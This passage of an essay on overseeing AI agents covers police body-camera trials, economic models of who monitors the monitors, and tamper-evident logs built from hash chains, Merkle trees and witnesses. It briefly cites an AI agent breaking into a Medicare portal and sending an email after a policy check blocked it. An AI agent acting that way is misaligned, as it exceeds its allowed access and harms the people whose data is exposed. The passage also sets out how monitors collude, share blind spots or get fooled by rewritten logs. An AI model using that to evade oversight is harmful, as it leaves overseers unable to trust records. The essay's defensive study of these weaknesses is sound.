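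Increasing trust is also a questionable goal. *SoK* asks why anyone should trust a system if transparency reveals only its faults. Australians who learned about the Medicare breach probably trusted OpenAI less, with good reason. If records help people stop trusting organisations that don't deserve it, falling trust can be a sign that the records are useful.

### Police body cameras

Records might still improve conduct even if hardly anyone reads them, because people may behave better when they know they are being recorded. Researchers have tested this with police body cameras. The theory is that officers who know they are on camera think they are more likely to be caught if they misbehave, so they show more restraint. The people they deal with may do the same.

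According to Inlander's *A Big Test of Police Body Cameras Defies Expectations*, an early experiment in Rialto, California, in 2012 suggested that cameras had a calming effect, and it was the most cited study for years. The researchers randomised shifts, so the same officer could work with a camera one day and without one the next. Habits formed while wearing the camera could have carried over to shifts without it, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

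In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (2019), Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock randomly assigned individual police officers in Washington, DC, 1,189 to wear cameras and 1,035 to go without. They measured outcomes over about seven months in each police district. Officers largely followed the assignment. Those with cameras uploaded an average of about 665 videos a year, compared with 14 for those without. The cameras had no statistically significant effect on any outcome, including use of force, complaints, arrests and prosecutions.

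An earlier version of the study, *Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras* (2017), reports a rate of 807 uses of force a year per 1,000 officers without cameras. The estimated effect of the cameras was an increase of 74, with a standard error of 87, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 12% to a rise of about 30%. A dramatic improvement is therefore very unlikely, but a modest one remains possible. For complaints, the interval excludes a fall of more than about 9%.

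Yokum and colleagues consider several explanations. Officers may have stopped noticing the cameras. Officers without cameras often worked alongside officers who had them, so both groups may have changed their behaviour, although the researchers found no shift in either group when the cameras arrived. Washington's police had also been through years of reform, which may have left less to improve. Finally, officers report their own uses of force, so cameras could lead them to use less force but report more of what they use. The researchers doubt that such a change in reporting hides a large effect.

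Other trials have found benefits. *Body‐worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020) combined 30 studies, most of them from the United States. Cameras reduced complaints by an estimated 16.6%, with a confidence interval from 30.0% to 0.7%, but it is unclear whether officers behaved better or people complained less. Use of force fell by an estimated 6.8%, but the interval ran from a fall of 19.5% to a rise of 7.9%. The review found some indication that force falls more where officers have little discretion over when to record. The evidence suggests that recording can change conduct somewhat in some places, but by much less than many people expected.

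Police cameras are only partly comparable to AI logs. Deterrence works on people who care about getting caught, so AI logs would have to deter the staff who develop and deploy an agent. Those staff are further removed from the agent's actions than an officer is from an arrest, so logs may deter them less. But a company can make an agent's logging automatic, which leaves less room for the discretion over recording that seems to make police cameras less effective.

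Logs may also add more information than police cameras do. An encounter with the police usually has at least two witnesses, and in Washington there are often bystanders with phones. When OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, there may have been no human witness. The null result from Washington is therefore a weaker guide to settings where the log may be the only evidence.

The trials also measured conduct more than accountability, and a camera that does not change an officer's behaviour could still help to settle what happened. Lum and colleagues say that existing research does not address whether cameras strengthen police accountability. The Washington trial provides some indirect evidence because it separated complaints that investigators upheld, did not uphold, or could not resolve for lack of facts. If footage had regularly settled disputes, there should have been fewer unresolved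 complaints, but none of the measured effects was significant. The court data were too limited to show much because they covered only the charges at the time of arrest.

The Washington trial varied whether officers recorded, but not how closely anyone watched the recordings. Two police departments in Arizona have since run six-month randomised trials of Truleo, a program that automatically reviews body-camera footage, according to *Does automated feedback impact the acceptability of AI-generated police body worn camera review?*. One trial had 35 officers and the other had 55, so both are probably too small to detect anything but a large effect on conduct.

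## Who checks the checkers: the regress argument

A program that reviews body-camera footage automatically reduces the amount people have to watch, but it also gives a police department something new to check, because it may miss misconduct or flag good policing. The department could ask a sergeant to recheck some of the results, but then somebody ought to find out whether the sergeant is careful. The same worry arises for any check, and it can be put as an argument with three premises:

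1. A system is trustworthy only if someone has checked it.
2. A check counts only if the checker is trustworthy.
3. Every checker is itself a system, whether a person, an organisation or a program, so the first premise applies to it too.

It seems to follow that each check needs another, in an endless regress of oversight. Nobody can carry out infinitely many checks, so the argument implies that no system is trustworthy, however much it logs.

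Each part of the email example has this problem. A program wrote the agent's transcript, and it may have skipped the blocked first attempt. An investigator could compare the transcript with the mail server's log, but another program wrote that. The investigator may be careless or biased, and even a careful one needs software to get through ten million entries. A search tool, for example, might silently drop some of them. Shark, in *AI auditing AI*, raises the same problem for AI systems that audit other AI systems.

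### From Juvenal to Shapiro

The question "who will guard the guards themselves?", now a slogan for the regress, comes from the Roman satirist Juvenal. He was mocking husbands who put their wives under guard, since he thought the guards were no more reliable than the wives. Plato had taken the opposite view about five centuries earlier. In *The Republic*, Glaucon agrees with Socrates that it would be absurd for a guardian of the city to need a guard. *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the Nobel lecture by the economist Hurwicz (2007), treats these two views as the extremes. Plato in effect rejects the first premise, because he thinks some people are fit to guard without anyone checking them. Juvenal mentions only one level of guards, but Hurwicz adds that a second level would need a third, and that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available".

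The sociology paper *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (Shapiro, 1987) explains why modern societies keep adding levels of checking anyway. People rely on strangers to act for them, for instance when they put savings in a pension fund or take a prescribed drug. They cannot watch these strangers, often could not judge the work if they did, and have little power to punish them. Shapiro calls this impersonal trust. To make it safer, societies create guardians such as licensing bodies, inspectors, auditors and insurers.

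But the guardians are also strangers acting on other people's behalf. They usually know more than the people they protect, use their own discretion and work out of sight. They can therefore lie, take bribes or ignore what they find, so societies appoint further guardians to control them. "So who guards the guardians? Trust does", Shapiro writes. Each new level reduces the need to trust the one below it, but people must then trust the new level.

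An extra guardian can make people less safe. Shapiro describes swindlers who told investors that an insurance company would guarantee their money. The company had no assets, its logo closely resembled that of the US deposit insurer, and the swindlers or their associates often ran it. The guarantee persuaded people to invest who might otherwise have stayed away. Honest guardians can also have a motive to keep quiet if the organisation they inspect pays them, as with an accounting firm that earns half its revenue from one client.

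Stricter controls also hinder work. Shapiro quotes the sociologist Cressey, who told accountants that controls tight enough to prevent all embezzlement would leave very little business to do. A company that requires three approvals for every email its agent sends may prevent most leaks, but the agent would then save it little work.

Shapiro describes such a spiral but doesn't prove that it must continue. She acknowledges that she paints in "very broad strokes", and she asks why people so rarely take the many opportunities to abuse trust. That question is a problem for the regress argument because, at any given time, the top level of guardians has nobody above it. If guardians behaved well only under supervision, corruption should spread down from the top of every institution. Often it doesn't, which suggests that something other than a further check keeps people honest.

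### Where a chain of checks can stop

Hurwicz tries to identify what that might be. He shared the Nobel Prize for work on mechanism design, the study of how to set rules so that people pursuing their own interests produce the result the designer wants. Economists had often assumed that players would choose only among the moves the rules allow. Hurwicz adds the illegal moves, such as taking a bribe, and calls the result the true game. Enforcement succeeds when players in the true game find the illegal moves less attractive than the legal ones.

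The second premise is too strong, because a fairly poor check on a reviewer can be enough to make the reviewer's own check reliable. Suppose a log reviewer could take $500 to ignore a violation, but has a 10% chance of being exposed and would then lose $10,000 in future pay. The expected loss is $1,000, so a purely selfish reviewer would refuse the bribe. Somebody still has to expose reviewers who take bribes, but that person can miss nine bribes out of ten.

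Hurwicz describes several places where a chain of guardians can stop. One is a physical device that needs no guard, like the spikes in some car parks that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. He thinks this is perhaps the least important case. Storage that does not allow entries to be deleted would be a rough equivalent for logs, though someone still has to install it correctly.

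The chain can also end with people whose ethics rule out corruption and who have enough power or respect to restrain others. Hurwicz calls them "intervenors" and thinks they may be rare but do exist, for example among judges. They are difficult to recognise, and a company's claim that its head of security is an intervenor gives outsiders no reason to believe it.

Elections are a third possibility. If inspectors are corrupt and their elected supervisors ignore it, voters can remove the supervisors, which gives the supervisors a reason to control the inspectors. Nobody needs to guard the voters in this role, because they are protecting themselves. But voters can only react to what they hear about. In the Medicare case, Australian voters and their representatives learned of the breach because OpenAI, the company they were checking, sent an email.

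Finally, officials can enforce the rules out of ambition rather than ethics. Hurwicz tells of an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Higher judicial officials then set up a sting operation, which led to arrests, advanced their own careers and protected them from blame. None of them held elective office, and Hurwicz doesn't assume that they were especially honest. He gives no names or dates and describes his evidence as "casual empiricism". A single case can refute the claim that a chain of corruption never ends, but it can't show how often ambitious officials prefer a prosecution to a share of the bribes.

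### Guardians in a circle

The three premises don't quite imply an endless chain, because two people who check each other satisfy all of them. To rule out that case, the argument needs a fourth premise, that a check is worthless if the checker depends on the party being checked.

Hurwicz describes a special case in which three guards form a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. He says the arrangement works if watching someone makes them truthful. That condition assumes that most of the problem is already solved. If guard 2 catches guard 1 stealing, guard 1 can threaten to invent a complaint about guard 3, who can then pressure guard 2.

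The criminologist Braithwaite (2006), in *Accountability and Responsibility Through Restorative Justice*, proposes a circle in which each guardian can check every other. He objects that a hierarchy of guardians fails when the top one is corrupt, and that the only remedy within the hierarchy is to add another above it. He thinks this happens often because institutions such as police departments tend to become corrupt from the top down. With five guardians, a hierarchy has four checking relationships and leaves the top guardian unchecked. A ring like Hurwicz's has five, and Braithwaite's circle has twenty, so any of the other four guardians can check one who misbehaves.

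His main example is restorative justice, in which victims, offenders and others affected by a crime meet to decide how to repair the harm. A prosecutor can check a meeting that abuses its power. A court, the media or a human rights group can check the prosecutor, and so can a later meeting that reports a complaint. Braithwaite (1997) had already argued for extending the separation of powers to private companies. For the email agent, this might mean a security team that doesn't report to the product team, an outside auditor, a regulator, and journalists who talk to the recipients of emails.

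Braithwaite's evidence comes from criminal justice. He cites Roche's survey of 25 restorative justice programmes in six countries, which found that participants holding one another to account provided more accountability in practice than prosecutors and courts did. Participants more often prevented outcomes that were too harsh, while courts and prosecutors more often prevented outcomes that were too lenient. This supports having several kinds of checker, but the survey did not test whether a circle can remove a corrupt guardian.

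Braithwaite acknowledges that people who deliberate face to face are prone to groupthink, so he wants outside checks as well. A circle also has no member who is obviously responsible for acting. If a security team, an auditor and a regulator all receive the same worrying report, each may assume that another is investigating.

### Paying the monitor to look

Even an honest checker may not bother to check. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012) begins with a restaurant owner, Ann, who is too busy to count the till herself. She hires Bob to count it each night and report any mismatch with the bills. If she pays Bob the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but also no reason to count. If she pays a bonus for each mismatch, he can claim one every night without opening the till.

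In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob doesn't know whether she has taken money, so he has to count to know which answer will earn his wage. The missing money is a planted case, a violation inserted to test whether a checker reports it.

Rahman uses two other characters, a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson, to work out the payments. The owner usually asks Friday to work but occasionally asks him in secret to shirk. Let μ be the probability that the owner asks Friday to work. Robinson earns 1/μ if he reports that Friday worked when the owner asked for work, and 1/(1 − μ) if he reports that Friday shirked when the owner asked for shirking. He earns nothing for a report that doesn't match the owner's request.

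Suppose the owner asks for work nine times in ten, so μ = 0.9, and that looking costs Robinson effort worth $1. The payments are then about $1.11 for a correct report of work and $10 for a correct report of shirking. If Robinson looks, he always reports correctly and earns on average 0.9 × $1.11 + 0.1 × $10 = $2, or $1 after his effort. If he doesn't look and always reports work, he is right nine times in ten and averages $1. If he always reports shirking, he is right one time in ten and again averages $1. Looking is no worse than guessing, and larger payments make it strictly better:

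| What Robinson does | Average gain with payments of $1.11 and $10 | Average gain with payments twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| Looks and reports the truth | $1 | $3 |
| Doesn't look, always reports work | $1 | $2 |
| Doesn't look, always reports shirking | $1 | $2 |

The owner only has to ask a question whose answer the owner already knows, without watching Robinson or believing in his good character. The drawback is that Friday sometimes shirks, although Rahman suggests that a harmless signal could serve instead, such as a change in the colour of Friday's socks. Planted cases can be rare only if the reward is large. If the owner plants one case in a thousand, Robinson must earn at least $1,000 for catching it, and Rahman accepts that real employers may be limited in what they can pay.

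Many organisations already do something similar. US airport security superimposes images of bombs on inspectors' screens. Police internal affairs units have dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see whether the officers hand them in. Workers who rate image quality on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, occasionally receive an image whose quality is already known. The Mechanical Turk example is closest to reviewing logs. A company could invent a transcript in which an agent emails customer data without approval, then slip it into a reviewer's queue. This would cost little and expose nobody's data.

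The regress seems to return with Ann, who could avoid paying Bob by denying that she took the money. Rahman answers this for a version with two workers, where the monitor can tell which of them shirked. Payments in that version pass only among the workers and the monitor, and always sum to zero, so the owner gains nothing by lying about the secret instructions. Nobody needs to monitor the owner, which in effect ends the regress.

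Rahman also addresses a subtler regress. Suppose the monitor finds a shortcut that no test could distinguish from proper monitoring, whatever the workers do. Then the shortcut must detect the workers' violations just as well, and the owner can let the monitor use it. The monitor might then find a further shortcut, but Rahman shows that this process stops under reasonable assumptions, such as a finite number of possible actions.

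How well planted cases test a log reviewer depends heavily on what the owner plants. A reviewer who learns to recognise the company's invented transcripts can look only for those and pass every test. Planted cases also can't test for a kind of violation that nobody at the company has thought of.

Ann's deal can also discourage Bob from reporting real thefts. If a waiter steals from the till on a night when Ann took nothing, Bob loses his wage by reporting the mismatch. So if thefts are more common than Ann's tests, a selfish Bob who finds a mismatch does better to keep quiet. Logs make this easier to fix, because a reviewer can point to the entry, and the company can pay for reports of real violations as well as planted ones.

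### When checkers make deals

Rahman admits that his contracts are vulnerable to collusion. Friday can tell Robinson what the owner asked for, and then neither needs to make an effort. He replies that Robinson and Friday could also reasonably ignore such talk, but concedes that when there are only two of them, nothing can stop Robinson from buying the information from Friday.

Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, treats collusion as the central problem. He says Hurwicz's circle seems vulnerable to it because each guard indirectly controls his own guard. He models a chain in which the first monitor investigates a possible crime, the second investigates the first monitor's accusation, and so on. Investigating takes effort and sometimes misses wrongdoing. No monitor has ethical motives, and any two neighbours in the chain can make a corrupt deal.

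A simplified example shows why such a chain gets expensive. Suppose an offender faces a $100 fine. The offender would pay up to $100 for silence, so the first monitor needs a reward of at least $100 for exposing the crime. But that reward also tempts the monitor to invent an accusation. If the second monitor has a 50% chance of detecting this, the fine for a false accusation must be at least $200. The first monitor would pay up to $200 to avoid that fine, so the second monitor needs a reward of at least $200. By the same reasoning, the third needs at least $400, and after ten doublings the reward exceeds $100,000.

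Rewards can grow more slowly than this, but Strulovici proves that they can't stop growing. If rewards have any upper limit, monitors far enough along the chain have no incentive to investigate honestly. The monitor just before them then has no incentive either, since the next report will be uninformative whatever he does. The same reasoning applies to each earlier monitor, back to the first. Strulovici concludes that no one will guard the guardians when rewards are limited and corruption is local.

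This is the most rigorous form of the regress, but it depends heavily on the assumptions that every pair of neighbours can make a deal and that everyone reasons backwards from a monitor who might be dozens of steps away. The incentives of an auditor forty levels up probably don't cause a real log reviewer to slack off. Strulovici concludes that institutions need some people who behave ethically, an idea close to Hurwicz's intervenors. He also notes that having two or more monitors at each level may make collusion harder, although they would then have to agree on their findings. Adding monitors in this way would be a step from a chain towards Braithwaite's circle.

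### What another layer adds

A checker who misses one violation in ten is still useful, but the premises treat trustworthiness as all or nothing. Suppose a company's agents commit 10,000 violations, and each layer of checkers re-examines everything the previous layer passed. If every checker misses 10% and their mistakes are independent, one layer misses 1,000 violations, two miss 100, and three miss 10, or 0.1% of the total.

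The company can then decide where to stop. If each missed violation costs $1,000 and each layer costs $50,000 to run, the second layer prevents $900,000 of harm and the third prevents $90,000. A fourth would catch only nine more violations, preventing $9,000 of harm, so the company has a good reason to stop at three even though it can't be certain it has caught everything. It should also count the false alarms. If each of the three layers wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions and the company investigates anything that any layer flags, it investigates about 3% of all harmless actions.

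Now suppose the checkers share a blind spot that covers 5% of violations. Perhaps the log has no entries for one kind of tool, so nobody who reads it can see what the agents did with that tool. Let b be the share of violations in the blind spot, m the share of the others that each checker misses, and n the number of layers. If mistakes outside the blind spot are independent, the share that all the layers miss is:

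b + (1 − b) × mⁿ

The second term shrinks with each layer, but b stays the same. To compare like with like, let each checker still miss 10% overall, which makes m about 5.3%:

| Layers | Missed out of 10,000, independent mistakes | Missed out of 10,000, shared 5% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 526 |
| 3 | 10 | 501 |
| 4 | 1 | 500 |

A test of any single checker would show the same 10% miss rate in both cases, so the company couldn't tell from individual scores which column it was in. If it wrongly assumed the checkers were independent, it would expect three layers to miss 10 violations, when they would actually miss 501. Planted cases could reveal the difference only if some of them fell in the blind spot.

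When the layers share a blind spot, a fourth layer of the same kind catches about one more violation. Suppose the company instead brings in an outsider who uses different evidence, such as complaints from people who received the emails. Even if the outsider is a much worse checker than any of the first three and catches only 30% of violations of every kind, the number missed falls from 501 to about 351.

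The regress argument shows that no finite set of checks can guarantee that a system is trustworthy, but a regulator or a customer rarely needs a guarantee. The chain can reasonably stop at someone with no motive to cheat, or at the point where another layer costs more than it saves. Dependent checkers remain a problem, and a worse one in practice than the endless chain, because they can make oversight fail after only two or three layers. If a security team, an outside auditor and a regulator all check the email agent by reading the same transcript, and the company that wrote it also pays the auditor, one missing entry can mislead all three.

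## Proving that a log has not been altered

If the company that runs the email agent also stores its log, an employee could delete the entry for the blocked email before any checker opens the file. Cryptography handles this particular problem well. If the company has prepared its log properly, anyone who suspects a change can check for one with a short calculation, without trusting the company or its auditor. The chain of checkers can reasonably end there, because a sceptic can repeat the calculation on another computer. The methods also take little computing power, and web browsers have relied on them for years.

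### A chain of three entries

A hash function turns data of any size into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. For SHA-256, a widely used hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two different pieces of data with the same hash. Trial and error would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, a number with 39 digits. Researchers did eventually find such a pair for SHA-1, an older function, so the security of a log depends on which hash function it uses.

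A hash chain ties each entry in a log to everything before it, because the keeper calculates each hash from the new entry and the previous hash together. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, write the rule as:

Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ)

Here Xᵢ is entry i, Cᵢ is the hash that goes with it, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end.

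Suppose the email agent's log has three entries, and an employee later changes "blocks" to "allows" in entry 2. Real SHA-256 hashes have 64 characters, but invented codes of four characters are enough to show what happens:

| Entry | What the hash covers | Hash in the log | Hash an auditor calculates after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent reads customer record | Entry 1 | 7a1e | 7a1e |
| 2. Policy check blocks email | Hash 1 and entry 2 | c94d | 3f62 |
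| 3. Agent sends revised email | Hash 2 and entry 3 | 05b8 | e170 |

When the auditor recomputes the hash for entry 2, the result is 3f62, but the log has c94d, so the edit is obvious. If the employee replaces c94d with 3f62, entry 2 passes the check but entry 3 fails, because its hash depends on entry 2's hash. Deleting entry 2 or swapping it with entry 3 would also produce mismatched hashes.

But the employee can also replace 05b8 with e170. All three hashes then match their entries, and an auditor who sees only this file cannot tell that anyone changed it. An ordinary computer could rewrite a million entries this way in about a minute at most.

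### Keeping a hash out of the company's hands

The employee's plan fails if somebody else already has a copy of 05b8. If the company sends its latest hash to an outside auditor every evening, the auditor can later recalculate the chain and compare the result with the copy. To pass this check, the employee would have to find a different history that also ends in 05b8, which the hash function makes impractical. Since the last hash depends on every earlier entry, one short code protects a log of any length. Crosby and Wallach mention a newspaper as one place to publish such a hash.

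A mismatch between hashes proves that someone changed past entries, but the auditor can't recover the original entries from a hash. Crosby and Wallach consider it impractical to stop a dishonest keeper from altering or destroying records it holds, so they aim only to detect the tampering. A company still needs backups to recover a lost log.

A digitally signed log still needs an outside copy of its hash. The company signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Nian and colleagues place signatures at the highest of their four levels of protection. But the company that keeps the log usually also holds the secret key, so it can rewrite the log and sign the new version. A signature is useful mainly because the company cannot later deny having issued the hash that the auditor holds.

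The outside copy also has to exist before the company has a reason to alter the log. If the hash is sent daily, an employee can still rewrite anything logged since the last one. If OpenAI had been giving a third party a daily hash of its transcripts at the time of the Medicare breach, Australian investigators could now confirm, without relying on OpenAI's word, that the transcripts have not changed since they were hashed. There is no sign that OpenAI altered them.

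In early work on secure logs, Schneier and Kelsey wanted to protect the entries a computer wrote before an attacker captured it, so they could trust the computer until then. Crosby and Wallach instead assume that the log's keeper may be dishonest from the start. Their assumption fits AI logs better, because a company that records its own agents may have something to hide.

### One entry in a billion

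Hash chains are slow to check. To confirm that one email belongs to the log, the auditor has to recalculate every link from that email to the end, so the company has to hand over all the later entries too, including those about other customers.

A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With four entries, the keeper first hashes each entry separately to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄, and then calculates:

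h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂)

h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

The root depends on all four entries, just as the last hash in a chain does. Suppose the auditor has the root and wants evidence that entry 3 is in the log. The company sends entry 3, h₄ and h₁₂. The auditor hashes entry 3 to get h₃, combines h₃ with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines h₁₂ with h₃₄, and compares the result with the root. If they match, entry 3 was in the log when the company issued the root. This method, called an inclusion proof, doesn't expose the text of the other three entries.

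Doubling the number of entries adds one level to the tree and only one hash to the proof. With SHA-256, each hash takes up 32 bytes:

| Entries in the log | Hashes in an inclusion proof | Size of the proof | Average size of the equivalent proof from a hash chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 | 320 bytes | about 16 kB |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 640 bytes | about 17 MB |
| 1,073,741,824 | 30 | 960 bytes | about 17 GB |

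A company can use less data than a short email to prove that a log of a billion entries contains a particular one. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach tested this on a log of 80 million events. Their program's proofs took up about 3 kB each, more than the hashes alone would need, but a hash chain would have required about 800 MB. The program could add 1,750 events a second on a single processor core.

As the log grows, the company issues new roots. A consistency proof shows the auditor that each new version of the log still contains the old entries in their old order. Suppose the auditor holds the root for the first four entries, and the log now has eight. The new root is the hash of the old root joined to h₅₆₇₈, the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The company sends h₅₆₇₈, and the auditor hashes it together with the old root. If the result equals the new root, the first four entries are unchanged,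 and the auditor can discard the old root. The proof takes a few more hashes when the number of old entries is not a power of two, such as three, but never more than about two for each level of the tree.

Crosby and Wallach also found a way to check that a search left nothing out. Normally, an investigator who asks a company for every email with customer data has to trust that the company handed over all of them. In their design, the program that creates an entry can attach a flag to it, such as "contains customer data", and every hash above that entry in the tree carries the flag too. If a branch has no flag, the investigator can skip it, because none of its entries are flagged. The company can thus prove that its list of flagged entries is complete. The same method lets it delete old entries and prove that it was allowed to delete each one, which would help a company that has to erase personal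 data after a fixed period.

If the agent's software fails to flag an email, the search will miss it, but the proof will still be valid. The company must also choose the flags when it sets up the log, so the method works poorly for kinds of harm nobody anticipated.

### Two versions of the same log

A dishonest company could still show different logs to different people, which cryptographers call a split view. Suppose two logs share their first 1,000 entries, but entry 1,001 is the blocked email in one and something harmless in the other. The company shows the harmless version to the regulator and the other to the engineers who fix the agent. Each version has its own roots and valid proofs. The regulator would find nothing wrong, because every new root is consistent with the earlier roots it has seen.

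Readers can expose a split view by comparing roots. If the company has signed two different roots for a log of 1,001 entries, the signatures prove that it issued both. But the readers may not know about each other, and by the time they compare roots they may already have relied on what they read.

Independent parties called witnesses can make the comparison routine. A witness remembers the last root it signed for a log, and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof. According to the specification *tlog cosignature*, readers can require signatures from enough witnesses before they trust an inclusion proof. Witnesses sign a short statement containing the log's name, the number of entries and the root. They don't need to see the entries, so a company could use witnesses even for transcripts containing private data. Sigsum, a design for public logs, has witnesses built in.

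The number of signatures matters. Suppose a log has five witnesses and readers insist on three signatures. To support two versions, the company needs three signatures on each, or six in total, so at least one witness must sign both. An honest witness would refuse, because the second version contradicts the first. With n witnesses and k required signatures, any two groups of signers have at least this many members in common:

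2k − n

The company can succeed only if every witness in the overlap is dishonest. If readers require three signatures out of five, the overlap may be just one witness, so one corrupt witness could be enough. If they require four, the overlap is at least three witnesses, and the company would have to corrupt all of them. But under the stricter rule, readers could not accept any new root if two witnesses went offline.

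All of this assumes that readers rely on the same witnesses. If the regulator trusts one group of five and the engineers trust five others, the company could show the regulator and the engineers different versions of the log. Readers must also trust the witnesses themselves, but the job is narrow enough for a simple program, and if a witness signs two conflicting roots, its signatures are evidence against it.

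### What systems for AI agents add

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, apply these methods to AI agents. Their program records each action in a hash chain and combines every 100 records into a Merkle tree. It then computes a hash that covers the new root and all earlier roots, and publishes that hash on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together and that no single party can easily rewrite. The blockchain serves the same purpose as the newspaper, because the company can't withdraw a hash after publishing it.

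Each record has eight parts, including the action the agent proposed, the result of any policy check, any human approval, what actually ran, and which other agent requested it. An auditor could use these to check compliance with the rule that a manager must approve each email. Bindschaedler and colleagues omit the model's written reasoning, partly because logging it raises privacy concerns and some AI providers may forbid customers to do so. This is a loss for investigators, since Ezell and colleagues ask for reasoning traces to find out why an agent acted as it did.

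The program can encrypt the contents of each record with a separate key and store them outside the chain. A company could then give an auditor the keys to three records out of a thousand and keep the rest private. The auditor can still check that each decrypted record matches its hash. This partly reconciles detailed logs with data protection, but the company has to preserve the encrypted contents, because without them the hashes prove only that the records existed.

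The added time, storage and expense are not good reasons to avoid these protections. With all of them switched on, recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds, compared with 20.3 for a plain log. About one event in a hundred took much longer, up to roughly 30 milliseconds, because the program had to prepare and sign a message to the blockchain. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

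A company can pay more to publish hashes more often, which shortens the period in which its newest entries are unprotected. If an agent performs one action a second and the program publishes a hash after every 100 actions, someone who takes over the computer can rewrite up to the last 100 seconds of entries. Publishing after every 10 actions reduces this to 10 seconds and raises the lower price to about $23. A dishonest company could also delay publication, so somebody has to watch for late hashes.

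Bindschaedler and colleagues then tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten different positions. The table gives the number of attempts, out of ten, that each level of protection detected:

| Protection | Edited entry | Deleted entry | Swapped entries | Second version of the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hash chain | 9 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Hash chain and Merkle trees | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
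| Both, with hashes on a blockchain | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The hash chain missed changes to the final entry because, in this design, an entry's hash is stored only in the next entry. The tens in the third row are weaker evidence than they look, because the simulated attacker seems to have changed entries without recalculating the hashes that depended on them. A company that rewrote its whole log would recalculate every hash. The test in the last column is closer to that case, and there only the published hashes detected the change. These results follow from the mathematics, so the experiment mostly confirms that the program works as intended. Nearly all the events were synthetic, although a timing test with 38 events from real coding agents showed a similar pattern.

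A separate test supports the view that the fields in a log matter more than its length. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a plain log for a particular policy check, they got 79 matches, only one of them correct. The same query on the structured records returned only the correct match, an improvement that did not depend on cryptography.

A blockchain may be unnecessary in many cases. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that, of the options they considered, only a blockchain works when two parties have not agreed in advance on whom to trust, for instance when one company's agent gives a task to another company's agent and something goes wrong. They accept that storage that prevents rewriting is enough for internal audits, and that a public log or a timestamping service may be cheaper for parties who have agreed on an auditor. A regulator can decide in advance whom to trust by naming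 the witnesses, so a law on AI logs would probably not need a blockchain.

Ordinary software faults can damage a log before cryptography can protect it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a system in which separate programs approve an agent's commands, run them and review the results. The programs share a log that they can add to but not rewrite. The log was complete when the programs wrote to it one at a time, but 9.66% of the records disappeared when two wrote at once, and 31.32% when eight did. Software that read the log skipped damaged lines without warning.

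Jing fixed the losses by locking the file during each write, which made writing about 4.5 times slower. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid them by sending all records through a single writer. Jing does not describe a hash chain, but one calculated from the surviving records would have passed every check despite the losses. Jing is an independent researcher who tested on one computer and reported the results in a preprint, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere, but any company can run the same test on its own logs.

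### What the calculation proves

If nobody has broken the hash function and somebody outside the company holds an earlier root, a successful check proves that the entries behind that root are still present, unchanged and in order. It doesn't prove that the entries were true or that the company recorded everything. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious program could put garbage into their log, which would then protect it like any other entry.

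The calculation can reveal an alteration only if someone performs it. Crosby and Wallach write that "tamper-evidence requires auditing", because a keeper who knows that nobody will check a particular root can alter the entries behind it without being detected. They therefore want every root to have some chance of being audited. A program can run these checks overnight. Reading the entries and recognising a problem is much harder to automate, and an intact log may contain a serious problem that no reader has noticed.

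### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that protects connections to websites. When a browser connects to a bank's site, the site presents a certificate, a signed file that confirms who controls the address. Organisations called certificate authorities issue these files and are supposed to check that the applicant controls the address. A browser trusts many authorities, so one careless or hacked authority can put everyone at risk. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates.

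Certificate Transparency was a response to that attack. The Internet Engineering Task Force's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), its current standard, is meant to let anyone audit both the authorities and the logs. Several independent organisations run the logs as Merkle trees. An earlier draft by Laurie explains that nobody has to trust a log blindly, because readers can compare roots and consistency proofs to check whether they were shown different versions of it. Many browsers reject a certificate unless at least two logs have signed for it. A wrong certificate can still get through, but the owner of the address can find it in the logs and report it.

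The internet company Cloudflare runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. An attacker with one of these certificates and its secret key could have impersonated the service, but only to users whose software trusted Fina and whose traffic the attacker could intercept. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) frankly describes what went wrong.

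Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal testing. It also submitted them to the public logs, where anyone could read them. It had revoked nine of them by the end of August 2025, five within about half an hour of issue. But the first public report that Cloudflare lists is a post on the website Hacker News on 1 September 2025, more than eighteen months after the first certificate was issued. Three certificates were still in force then, including one issued in May.

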